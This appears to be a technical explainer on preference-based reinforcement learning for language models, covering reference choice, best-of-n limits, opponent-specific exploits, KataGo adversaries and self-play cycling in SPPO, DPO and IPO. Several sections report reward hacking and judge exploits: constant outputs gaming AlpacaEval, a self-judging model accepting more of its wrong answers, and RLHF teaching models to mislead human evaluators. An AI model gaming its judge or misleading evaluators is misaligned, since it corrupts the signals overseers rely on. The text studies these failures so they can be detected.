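The reference response often comes from the policy as it was before training. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case for a judge who always prefers the response with the higher reward. The opponent there is the starting policy's full distribution of responses, so a single stored response is a noisy substitute for it.

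A response's win rate is then the share of the starting policy's samples that it outscores, plus half the share that it ties with. Only its rank among those samples matters. Suppose the starting policy gives a bad response 30% of the time, a fair one 60% and a good one 10%. Their win rates are 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95, whether the good response is slightly better than the fair one or vastly better. (Beirami and colleagues use the same probabilities but print 0.3 and 0.75 for the first two win rates, which doesn't match their formula.)

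Ordinary RLHF accounts for how much better one response is than another, so an exceptional response gets an especially large boost. But when the reward is the win rate against the starting policy, a response better than 99.9% of that policy's samples earns only 0.9 percentage points more than one better than 99% of them. Comparisons with the reference therefore provide less signal as the policy improves, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

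#### How high best-of-n sampling can go

Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without training it. The model writes n responses, and a scorer picks the best. Beirami and colleagues proved that this wins at most

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

of comparisons with a single response from the same model. To see why, imagine n + 1 samples, of which n go to the best-of-n side and one to the opponent. Each is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the opponent holds the best one with probability 1/(n + 1). Ties lower the win rate. If the model has only two possible responses and gives each half the time, best-of-n can't win more than 75% however large n is.

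The limit is 80% for 4 samples, 94% for 16 and 99% for 100. If repeated samples rarely tie and the judge agrees with the scorer, a trained model that beats its starting point 80% of the time has done no better against that opponent than best-of-4 could without any training. If the judge sometimes prefers the lower-scoring response, best-of-4 would have a lower win rate.

The result holds for any scorer, including one that only counts words, so a high win rate is no evidence of quality when the same scorer picks the response and judges the comparison. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for three models on grade-school math problems, the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising as the number of samples grew, but accuracy peaked and then fell.

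### Writing-RL's test of weak and strong references

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of reference quality. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already fine-tuned on writing, to write long articles. Qwen-Plus judged each response against a reference. To save money, they ran each comparison in only one order, with the policy's response second. LLM judges tend to favor the first response, so this made every reference somewhat harder to beat.

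They then changed the source of the references, keeping them fixed throughout each training run, and measured the result on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks:

| References | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 83.71 |
| The policy's own starting responses | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| Best available response to each prompt | 82.51 |

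Lei and colleagues conclude that weak references stop being useful once the policy beats them easily, while very strong ones give too few wins early on and destabilize training. Their results support the second point much better than the first. Training against the best available references left the model 1.2 points worse than before. A lack of wins alone should have left its score roughly unchanged, so something went wrong in training. But using the policy's own responses as references scored only 0.18 points lower than using Qwen-Plus's, and the Qwen-Plus score had a standard deviation of 0.23 across three evaluation runs. The harm from weak references was therefore small in this test, though it might grow in a longer run. The policy was also at a disadvantage because its response always appeared second, which may have kept its own responses useful as references for longer.

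Having a reference helped more than which of the first three references was used. The model reached only 84.50 when the judge scored each response on its own.

The strongest references more likely failed because too few verdicts were informative than because of the KL penalty. The penalty probably wasn't the cause, since its coefficient was only 0.001. With that coefficient, the formula above implies that even a gap of 1.6 points would outweigh a strong preference in the anchor.

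#### Moving each prompt to a stronger reference

Lei and colleagues' main method, dynamic reference scheduling, raises the difficulty separately for each prompt:

1. Before training, collect responses from the starting policy and four stronger models: Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.
2. Have a judge model rate them, and sort each prompt's responses from weakest to strongest.
3. Begin with the weakest response as the reference.
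4. When the policy wins, use the next response on the list the next time that prompt comes up. After a tie or a loss, keep the same reference.
5. Once a prompt reaches its strongest response, keep that one.

They compared this with two alternatives. One mixed all the training examples without a schedule, and the other divided the data in advance into two sets of different difficulty. The scores are averages over WritingBench and two other writing benchmarks:

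| Schedule | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.17 | 0.10 |
| No schedule | 83.41 | 0.23 |
| Static | 83.83 | 0.54 |
| Dynamic | 84.49 | 0.37 |

More than half of the total gain came from reinforcement learning without any schedule. The dynamic schedule added another 1.08 points, a large gain compared with the spread between runs. Its 0.66-point lead over the static schedule is less certain.

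The schedule probably rarely used the strongest references. Each run had about 400 steps of 32 prompts, drawn from a set of 3,000, so each prompt came up about four times. The policy had to beat four references before training against the fifth. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from starting with easy references and avoiding the hardest ones.

One win is weak evidence that the policy is ready for a harder reference. A policy that beats the current reference only 30% of the time has a 76% chance of winning at least once in four attempts. The algorithm never moves a prompt back to an easier reference, so a lucky win can leave the prompt with a reference that is too hard.

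### Choosing a reference and deciding when to replace it

The policy's own starting responses are a sensible default. They cost little to produce, match its level and worked almost as well as any other fixed reference in Writing-RL. Stronger references cost more. Lei and colleagues spent $609 on responses from the four stronger models, mostly on Claude, compared with about $54 on judging for each training run, although they could reuse the responses in later runs.

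Researchers can test a candidate set of references by sampling about eight responses per prompt from the starting policy and calculating its win rate on each prompt. The share of prompts with both wins and losses is a better check than the average win rate. A policy that always wins on half the prompts and always loses on the other half averages 50%, but none of those prompts gives GRPO any signal. Prompts where the policy never wins need a weaker reference.

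Whether to use more than one reference per prompt depends on the reward. Fu and colleagues found one enough, but their reward model gives a graded probability, which can distinguish any two responses with different scores. A judge that only picks a winner divides responses into those that beat the reference and those that don't. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count how many of a small set of references each new response beats, and they report better results with more references. Two references of different strengths can also stay useful for longer than one. With references scoring 0 and 5, responses scoring 4 and 6 differ by 24 points in average win rate, compared with 1.6 points against the weaker reference alone.

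Even a well-matched reference may not reliably distinguish similar responses. Zhang and colleagues trained a travel-planning agent by ranking groups of eight attempts. When they ranked each group by comparing the other seven attempts with the current policy's most predictable output, the trained agent had an average win rate of 27.8% on their benchmark. Comparing every pair gave 32.9% but took 28 comparisons per group instead of 7. Nearly all the difference came from one of the five kinds of task, searching for nearby places, and the single reference did better on another. The extra comparisons may therefore be worthwhile only on some tasks.

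Stronger stored responses don't always bring large gains in related methods either. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on stored pairs of responses. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the preferred response in each pair with the best of several samples from a model, as rated by a reward model. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original data 52.7% of the time. After a second round, the new policy beat the first-round policy 52.1% of the time and the one trained on the original data 58.6% of the time. This is only indirect evidence about references, because Kim and colleagues improved the response that the policy learns to prefer, not the one it has to beat.

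It is reasonable to replace a reference once the policy wins about 75% to 80% of recent comparisons on that prompt. At a 75% win rate, the variance of the reward is still three quarters of its maximum. At 90%, it is about a third, and 43% of groups of eight responses contain only wins. Estimating the win rate from several samples avoids replacing the reference after one lucky win. If the policy then loses nearly every comparison with the new reference, training should return to the old one. The replacement can be the next response on a prepared list or a sample from the latest policy.

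The win rate will usually fall after a switch to a stronger reference, even though the policy hasn't become worse. In the Bradley–Terry example, the win rate of the response scoring 6 drops from 99.8% to 73.1% when a reference scoring 5 replaces one scoring 0. Training logs should therefore record the reference used for each win rate, and progress is easier to follow against a separate, fixed opponent. If the preference data contain cycles, it helps to re-rank a few responses against the new reference before switching.

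## Checking that a gain holds against other opponents

A policy that trains against one opponent may learn to write better responses, or it may only learn to beat that opponent. Its win rate in training rises either way. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *L2E*, a study of how to exploit opponents in games, that fixing the opponent's policy turns a two-player game into a single-player problem. The opponent becomes part of the environment and its habits are built into the reward, so training can't separate the two outcomes. To check a gain, a developer needs to test the policy against opponents that played no part in training.

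### Opponent-specific exploits and judge exploits

An opponent-specific exploit raises the policy's win rate against the training opponent but not against others, because it relies on that opponent's weaknesses. A judge exploit raises the win rate against any opponent, because weaknesses in the judge lead it to overrate the policy's responses.

Answer length can produce either a judge exploit or an adaptation to one opponent. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, a policy that pads its answers exploits the judge and beats every opponent that writes less. If the judge instead prefers the longer answer unless it is more than twice as long as the other, a 390-word answer beats a 200-word reference. But it loses to a 150-word answer, because it is more than twice as long, and to a 500-word answer, because it is shorter. A policy that has learned to write 390 words has adapted to little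 more than the length of its reference.

The second judge prefers 390-word responses to 200-word ones, 200 to 150, and 150 to 390, so its preferences form a cycle. If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, one response is best against every opponent, and a policy that can give that response gains nothing by exploiting a particular opponent's weaknesses. The tests for cycles and transitivity violations therefore give a rough indication of the risk of opponent-specific exploits, but not of judge exploits, because a judge that always prefers the longer answer is exploitable even though its preferences are consistent.

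### Change the opponent, then the judge

Two tests can help distinguish a gain that depends on the opponent from one that depends on the judge. The first test replaces only the opponent, and the second replaces only the judge. In each test, the gain is the trained policy's win rate minus the starting policy's win rate under the same conditions.

| Gain with a new opponent, same judge | Gain with the same opponent, new judge | Likely explanation |
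|---|---|---|
| Remains | Remains | Real improvement, or an error that both judges share |
| Disappears | Remains | Opponent-specific exploit |
| Remains | Disappears | Judge exploit |
| Disappears | Disappears | Judge error limited to this opponent's responses, or noise |

The last row can occur when a judge is wrong about one pairing and right about most others. A policy that always faces the same opponent has many chances to find such an error and keep earning reward from it. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) gives a reason to expect these errors from preference models that learn each pair separately. A reward model pools all the comparisons that involve a response, so an error on one pair tends to average out. In an example with K responses and the same number of annotations for both models, the upper bound on the pairwise model's error is larger by a factor of about √K,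 or 4 for 16 responses, though these bounds aren't measured error rates.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) describes a judge swap of this kind. Policies were always compared with GPT-4's answers, first using the reward model that stood in for human annotators as the judge, and then using GPT-4. A policy counted as "hacked" if it improved under the reward model but got worse under GPT-4. That rule is fairly lenient, since a policy whose gain disappears under GPT-4 doesn't count as hacked unless it also gets worse.

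### The KataGo adversaries

A clear case of an opponent-specific exploit comes from the board game Go, where the rules, not a judge, decide the winner. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, and trained adversary programs solely to beat it. Their strongest adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

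The adversary had not learned to play Go well. One of the researchers, a novice, played it and won. The adversary then played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues treat this cycle as the sign of an exploit, because a program that was simply stronger than KataGo would beat the amateurs too. The test was slightly unfair to the adversary, which planned its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo. But the researchers doubt that an accurate model of the humans would have made much difference.

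The adversary also did much worse against other strong programs and against a retrained KataGo:

| Opponent | Adversary's result |
|---|---|
| KataGo, the training opponent | won 97.3% |
| Leela Zero | won 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | won 3.5% |
| KataGo retrained, May 2023 version | won 0 of 50 games |
| The same version, after more training for the adversary | won 47% |

The wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are few, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, so both programs seem to share some of KataGo's weakness. An exploit can work against a group of similar opponents and fail against others, so held-out opponents from the same model family as the training opponent are a weak test.

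The last two rows matter most for anyone who retrains a model after finding an exploit. KataGo's developers started a small fraction of its practice games from positions that resembled the adversary's games, and this stopped the original adversary. After further training, however, the adversary won 47% of its games, even though KataGo searched much more deeply in those games than in the 50 it won against the original adversary.

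Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found the same pattern in a later version of KataGo. The original adversary won 0% of games against that version, but 92% after more training, which used 8% of the computing power spent on the defense. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. Afterwards they played every adversary against every version. With a moderate amount of search, each version typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Yet a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final version's training compute, beat that version in 81% of games, even though results against past adversaries alone would have made it look nearly safe.

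Go offers more opportunities for exploits than most preference training does. Each Go player responds to the other's moves, so an adversary can lead its opponent into mistakes. When a judge compares two finished responses, neither response has influenced the other, so a policy can exploit only the way the judge compares them. Debates and negotiations between models are closer to Go because the models respond to each other.

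### Judge exploits can survive a change of judge

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model giving constant, irrelevant outputs could reach an 86.5% length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. This is a judge exploit, since people would never prefer such an output to a real answer from any model.

A judge exploit can also develop without anyone trying to cheat. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, answer grade-school math problems and judge its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge saw one answer at a time, so no opponent was involved. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted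 ones, the gap between acceptance and accuracy did not grow.

Zhou also gave the model's wrong answers to other judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each one accepted:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

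Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including judges from other companies. A developer who switched to Gemma as the judge would have seen a similar gain and might have taken it for a real improvement. Llama's acceptance rate rose much less, so a gain that shrinks under a second judge is a warning. But only the answer key, which no judge had seen, showed how large the problem was.

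The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, so it can be large only when the model makes many mistakes. Zhou deliberately kept that share high by having the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, its accuracy was much higher and the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The 0.74 gap in the main experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the gap for a capable model on easy problems.

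When there is no answer key, it can help to have the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the candidate. Qwen3-4B accepted 1.2% of wrong answers this way, compared with 72% when the instructions only told it to recompute the answer. But the judge must be able to solve the problem, and the change made a smaller judge worse on coding tasks. The method is also hard to apply to stories or advice, where two good answers can differ completely. People usually compare those responses instead. Human comparison is also imperfect, and Zhou cites research in which RLHF taught models to mislead human evaluators.

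### Evidence of opponent-specific exploits in language models is thin

To show directly that a gain depends on the opponent, researchers would have to train a language model on pairwise rewards against one reference, find that the gain disappears against other opponents under the same judge, and confirm with human raters that the original gain was not a judge error. Little published work comes close, and the best parallels come from games.

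In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play 50-round matches of hide-and-seek, with one point won or lost per round. Against a simple program that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss, a model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 38.3 points per match as the seeker and 33.4 as the hider. Against GPT-5.4, it lost an average of 8.6 points as the seeker and 17.5 as the hider. The model seems to have learned to exploit a predictable opponent, but this difference may have existed before training, since Xie and colleagues have no matching results for the model from that stage.

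*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and *MARSHAL* (2025) both report that language models trained on games against fixed opponents overfit, but their evidence is mostly about other tasks. *MARSHAL* found that the models did worse on games outside their training, and *SPIRAL* also measured scores on reasoning benchmarks. A model could do poorly on a new game for many reasons besides a change of opponent.

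The evidence from ordinary preference training, by contrast, weakly suggests that gains carry over to other opponents. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model against one with 1.5 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on AlpacaEval, which uses a different opponent, rose from about 33 to between 37 and 38. In Lei and colleagues' writing experiments, most of the fixed references also led to higher scores on a separate benchmark. These results show that the gains were not confined to the training opponent, but they don't prove that the writing improved, because a judge exploit could also carry over to a new opponent.

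Real responses may also leave less room for this kind of exploit than the running example suggests. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* examined samples of 64 responses to a prompt. In 73.8% of the samples, the response with the highest average win rate also beat each of the other 63 head to head. Even then, another response can have a higher win rate against a particular opponent, as the earlier example without a cycle showed. In the remaining 26.2% of samples, the response with the highest average win rate lost to or tied with at least one other.

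On this evidence, developers should probably worry about judge exploits first. But they can't detect an opponent-specific exploit from a win rate against a single opponent, so few cases may be known partly because people rarely look for them.

### How to check a trained policy

1. Set some opponents aside before training, and don't use them to tune settings or pick a checkpoint. Choose models from other families that are about as strong as the policy, since a gain is hard to see against an opponent that almost always loses. Include at least one whose answers differ clearly from the training reference in length or style.
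2. Make a cross-play table, which gives the win rate of every policy against every other. Include the starting policy, the trained policy, policies trained in other ways, the training opponent and the held-out opponents. Use the same judge and prompts throughout, and show each pair in both orders.
3. For each opponent, subtract the starting policy's win rate from the trained policy's. Look at these gains one by one, because an average can hide a loss.
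4. Ask people to compare the trained policy's responses with the training opponent's and with those of at least one held-out opponent. They should not know which model wrote which response. With 200 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, enough to confirm a gain of 15 points but not one of 3.
5. Search for a response or policy that beats the trained one.

A trained policy that loses to most held-out opponents may be exploiting its training opponent, or it may just be weak. The cross-play table helps distinguish the two because it also shows how the other policies do against the training opponent. If they beat that opponent more often than the trained policy does, the trained policy hasn't found a good exploit.

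Full tables take a lot of compute when there are many checkpoints. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) had 60 checkpoints from six algorithms, or 1,770 pairs. It first measured each checkpoint's win rate against the reference policy, then kept the best two per algorithm, leaving 66 pairs. If the screening opponent is also the training opponent, this shortcut favors the checkpoints that have adapted most to that opponent. Screening against a held-out opponent takes the same amount of compute, but the final table then needs another opponent, because the held-out one was used to choose the checkpoints.

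#### Searching for a response that wins

The search that takes the least compute samples many responses to each prompt from several models and looks for those that beat the trained policy's response. The winner's win rate then needs to be measured again with new comparisons, because the winner may have been lucky. For example, if 64 candidates are all exactly as good as the trained policy's response, and the judge compares each with it ten times, there is a 97% chance that at least one candidate wins eight or more times.

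*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) avoids this problem by splitting the data. The study had language models play a guessing game in which predictable players lose money. It chose the opponent's best move from half of each model's replies, then calculated the opponent's payoff on the other half. These opponents earned 16% to 56% more than they would have at the game's equilibrium, depending on the model. For responses to prompts, the equivalent is to select the winner with one set of verdicts and report its win rate from another.

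A stronger way to search for an opponent that beats the trained policy is to hold that policy fixed and train a new one against it. This method defeated KataGo after KataGo had become almost immune to the old adversaries. It requires another training run, and the new policy may win by exploiting the judge, so people should also check some of its wins. Even if the search fails, the trained policy may still do badly against some other opponent. Getting a good result against every opponent calls for training on the worst-case win rate.

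A trained policy can lose to a response that is simply better, so a loss alone doesn't show that the policy exploits its training opponent. The next step is to compare the winner with the training opponent. If the training opponent usually beats the winner, the three form a cycle, as KataGo, its adversary and the amateurs do, and the trained policy has probably adapted to its opponent. If the winner also beats the training opponent, and more often than the trained policy does, it may simply be better.

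#### The check on the running example

Suppose the starting policy gives A, B and C equally often, and training it against an opponent that always gives C has produced a policy that always gives B. One held-out opponent always gives A, and the other always gives B.

| Opponent | Starting policy's win rate | Trained policy's win rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the training opponent | 60.0% | 90.0% | +30.0 points |
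| B | 43.3% | 50.0% | +6.7 points |
| A | 46.7% | 30.0% | −16.7 points |
| Average | 50.0% | 56.7% | +6.7 points |

The training log would show a gain of 30 points. The average over all three opponents also shows a gain, and only the separate result against A shows that training made the policy worse against A. The policy gains slightly against B because the trained policy ties with itself, whereas the starting policy lost slightly more often than it won.

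A search for a response that beats B finds A, which wins 70% of the time, but C beats A 60% of the time. Since B beats C, the three responses form a cycle, and B's large gain depends on having C as the opponent.

This also rules out a judge that overrates B against every opponent, since the same judge prefers A to B. The judge could still be wrong about B and C specifically, so the most useful human comparison is between those two. If people also prefer B about 90% of the time, the preference is real and the gain is specific to the opponent. If they choose B only half the time, the judge is wrong about that pair, and the developer should fix or replace the judge before changing the opponent.

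## Replacing the opponent with the latest policy

A fixed reference gives less and less signal as the policy learns to beat it. Self-play avoids this by using the latest version of the policy as the opponent, so the opponent improves whenever the policy does. A policy wins half of its comparisons with itself, and rewards vary most at that win rate. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (Zhong, Zhou and Peng, 2020) describes the same advantage in games, where the learner always faces an opponent of similar strength.

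Self-play also needs no stored references. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPPO, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 60,000 prompts without any responses written by people or stronger models. A preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters compared the responses. The Mistral model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by more than 11 points, to 28.5%.

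The signal can still run out if the policy gives nearly the same response every time, because the judge's verdicts are then mostly noise. Cycles in the preferences are a more serious problem, because each version of the policy can beat the one before it and the policy can still end up where it started.

### Exact best responses never settle

Suppose a developer starts with a policy that always gives A in the running example, then repeatedly replaces the current policy with the best response to it.

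| Step | Opponent | New policy | Reported win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 60% |
| 2 | C | B | 90% |
| 3 | B | A | 70% |

After three steps the policy gives A again, and the cycle repeats. The training log shows a clear win at every step, with an average win rate of 73%, but the policy makes no lasting progress. Averaging the policies doesn't solve the problem either, because the cycle spends equal time on A, B and C, and B beats an even mixture of them 56.7% of the time.

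If preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, the same response is best against every opponent, so exact best responses reach it in one step. The existence of a Condorcet winner alone doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Suppose one response beats each of three others 55% of the time, while each of those three beats the next in a cycle 90% of the time. If training starts from any of the three, the best response is always the one that beats the current response 90% of the time, so training never chooses the Condorcet winner.

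### Small steps circle the equilibrium

Real training moves the policy only part of the way toward the best response. The earlier KL formula describes such a step if the latest policy, π_t, is both the opponent and the KL anchor. Writing η for 1/τ, so that a larger η means a larger step, the formula becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, w_t(y)\big)}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_z \pi_t(z)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, w_t(z)\big)$$

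where w_t(y) is the win rate of response y against π_t. This is the multiplicative weights update. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its win rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The new policy never loses to the old one on average, because leaving the policy unchanged would already give a win rate of 0.5 and no KL penalty.

With η = 10, which corresponds to the τ = 0.1 of the earlier examples, and an even starting policy, the running example develops like this:

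| Updates so far | A | B | C | Next policy's win rate against this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 54% |
| 4 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 9 | 34% | under 0.1% | 66% | 52% |
| 12 | 2% | 11% | 87% | 79% |
| 13 | under 1% | 85% | 15% | 56% |
| 17 | 78% | 22% | under 0.1% | 54% |

The policy still goes from A to C to B and back to A, but more gradually. It also moves further from the equilibrium policy π*, which gives A 4/7 of the time, B 1/7 and C 2/7. A short proof shows that this distance, measured by KL(π* ‖ π_t), increases for any step size.

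1. Substituting the update into the KL divergence shows that one update changes the distance by log Z_t − η P(π* beats π_t).
2. In this example every response scores 0.5 against π*, so P(π* beats π_t) is 0.5.
3. Z_t is the average of exp(η w_t(y)) over the policy's responses. The average of w_t(y) is 0.5, since the policy ties with itself. The exponential function curves upward, so Z_t is at least exp(η/2).
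4. The change is therefore never negative. It is zero only if all the policy's responses have the same win rate, which in this example happens at the equilibrium or if the policy gives only one response.

For small steps, the increase is about η²/2 times the variance of the win rates. Linearizing the update near the equilibrium shows that with η = 1, one lap takes about 59 updates and leaves the policy about 40% further from the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 590 updates and adds only 3.4%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the policy circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. Zhong and colleagues report such orbits for self-play in rock-paper-scissors. Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021) note in *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* that multiplicative weights diverges even in simple games.

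The outward drift can look like convergence. In the run with η = 10, A stays the most common response for 7 updates on the first lap and about 18 on the second, while C's probability falls below one in ten million. With exact calculations, C's probability would eventually recover. But training on sampled responses would almost certainly never draw C again, so the policy would settle on A even though C beats A 60% of the time.

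Small steps can find a Condorcet winner, which is an advantage over exact best responses. Such a response has a win rate above 0.5 against any policy that sometimes gives a different response, so its probability keeps rising if the steps are small enough. About three quarters of the samples in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* contained a Condorcet winner. If these samples are typical, endless circling could affect at most about a quarter of prompts.

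Some gradual methods converge instead of circling. *Game dynamics and Nash equilibria* (Viossat, 2012) describes a population in which a small fraction of players at a time switches to the current best response. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, this process converges to the equilibrium. The paper also constructs games in which the process eliminates every strategy played in the equilibrium. Those games are not zero-sum, so the examples don't apply to preference games, which are zero-sum once 0.5 is subtracted from each preference probability.

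### The average of the policies converges

Although the latest policy drifts outward, the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium if the steps are small enough. To see why, take the logarithm of the update for one response y and add up the first T updates:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{T+1}(y)}{\pi_1(y)} = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t(y) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log Z_t$$

The left side can't exceed log(1/π₁(y)), since no probability is greater than 1. A standard bound, Hoeffding's lemma, says that log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Dividing by ηT then gives

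$$P(y \text{ beats } \bar\pi_T) \le \frac12 + \frac{\log\big(1/\pi_1(y)\big)}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}$$

where π̄_T is the average of the first T policies. With the best choice of η, no response in the running example can beat the average policy more than 57.4% of the time after 100 updates, or 50.7% after 10,000. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for SPPO, in which the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

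The bound is weaker for language models because any particular long response has very low probability. If log(1/π₁(y)) is 200, which is plausible for a response of a few hundred words, the bound after 10,000 updates is still 60%.

Using the average policy is also awkward, because it means choosing a saved checkpoint at random to respond to each prompt, and some answers would come from early, weaker checkpoints. Storing 1,000 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16-bit precision would take about 14 terabytes, though far less if training changes only a small adapter. Averaging the models' weights produces a single model, but its response probabilities aren't the average of theirs. Lee and colleagues say that averaging is usually impossible with neural networks and describe one workaround, which trains a separate network to imitate the average. Most developers keep the latest policy,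 even though the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

### How SPPO, iterative DPO and online IPO choose opponents

These three methods all use the policy's own samples as opponents, but they differ in how often they update the opponent and in what they use as the KL anchor.

| Method | Opponent | When the opponent changes | KL anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | several samples from the policy at the start of the round | every round | the same policy |
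| Iterative DPO | another sample from the policy at the start of the round | every round | the latest or the original policy, depending on the version |
| Online IPO | another sample from the current policy | every training step | the original policy |

#### SPPO

SPPO approximates the multiplicative update. In each round, the policy generates K responses to a prompt, and a preference model compares them with one another. SPPO then trains the policy so that the log of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one approaches η(win rate − 0.5). With exact win rates and a perfect fit, SPPO would follow nearly the same path in the running example as the one shown in the table above. SPPO's guarantee covers the average of the policies across rounds, but the algorithm passes only the latest policy to the next round.

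#### Iterative DPO

In iterative DPO, the latest policy writes pairs of responses, a judge picks the winner of each pair, and DPO trains the policy on the results before the next round. Wu and colleagues point out that DPO wasn't designed for repeated rounds and isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

DPO should also circle if each round uses pairs written by the latest policy. Munos and colleagues' result on reward models implies that the scores DPO fits rank responses by their win rates against the policy that wrote the pairs. When the scores are close, their differences are about four times the differences in win rate. If the latest policy is also the KL anchor, one fully optimized round is therefore roughly a multiplicative update with η = 4/τ. At τ = 0.1, η is 40, four times the step size in the table, although real training usually stops well short of the optimum.

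Wu and colleagues found that models trained with iterative DPO and iterative IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they were optimized for the preference model's score, while SPPO's gains were more consistent. The models could have gotten worse because they exploited the preference model rather than because they cycled.

#### Online IPO

Online IPO draws two new responses from the current policy at every training step. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) show in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the method's gradient matches a simple self-play update with two samples per prompt, up to scaling and clipping. The KL penalty keeps pulling the policy toward a fixed anchor, which can counteract the outward drift. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges if the penalty is strong enough, but they don't know whether it also converges under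 a weak penalty, which their proof doesn't cover.

The study tested a weak penalty, τ = 0.01, on rock-paper-scissors, where each choice always beats one of the others and always loses to the third. The KL anchor assigned the three choices probabilities of 61%, 33% and 6%. Online IPO was less stable than EGPO and Nash Prox, two methods designed to damp the circling. All three sometimes moved further from the equilibrium, as measured by the policy's shortfall against its strongest opponent after accounting for the KL penalty, even though the learning rate shrank during training. The test didn't include SPPO or iterative DPO.

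A larger test used 100 responses and preferences that Bradley–Terry can't represent. Online DPO, which collects new pairs throughout training, diverged in this test. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute this to DPO not being designed to solve games with such preferences.

The same weakness didn't appear when Gemma 3 4B was trained on ordinary prompts. Online DPO beat online IPO in 52.8% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. Against the model that both started from, online IPO won 93.6% of comparisons and online DPO won 93.3%, a difference well within the noise. These win rates exclude the pairs, about 40% of the total, on which the judge's preference changed when the order of the responses changed. The result suggests that a method can fail in a strongly cyclic game and still do well with a real judge over a short training run.

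### Using other responses in the group as opponents

GRPO already samples a group of responses to each prompt, so the simplest form of self-play rewards each response with the share of the others that it beats. Every comparison produces one win and one loss, or two half-wins if it is a tie, so the average reward in the group is always 0.5 and stays flat during training, whether the responses are all excellent or all terrible.

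GRPO can still learn because it rewards responses for doing better than the group average. On average, a response's advantage is its win rate against the current policy minus 0.5. Each update is therefore a small self-play step, and the policy can cycle as it does under the multiplicative update.

#### Why the update doesn't climb any objective

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) splits a pairwise reward into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. Both responses receive the symmetric part equally, as with a bonus for being different from each other. In the antisymmetric part, one response gains what the other loses, as with a preference probability minus 0.5.

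The antisymmetric part moves reward between responses without changing the total, so it doesn't appear in the true gradient of the group's total reward. But GRPO's expected update includes it, with a weight of K/(K − 1) for a group of K responses. This part provably makes the policy rotate and generally keeps the update from being the gradient of any objective.

In the running example, as the policy shifts gradually from always giving A to always giving C, C's win rate stays 0.1 higher than A's. As it shifts from C to B, B leads C by 0.4, and as it shifts from B back to A, A leads B by 0.2. These gains add up to 0.7. If the updates were climbing some objective, the gains would add up to zero because the policy ends where it started, so the updates are not climbing any objective.

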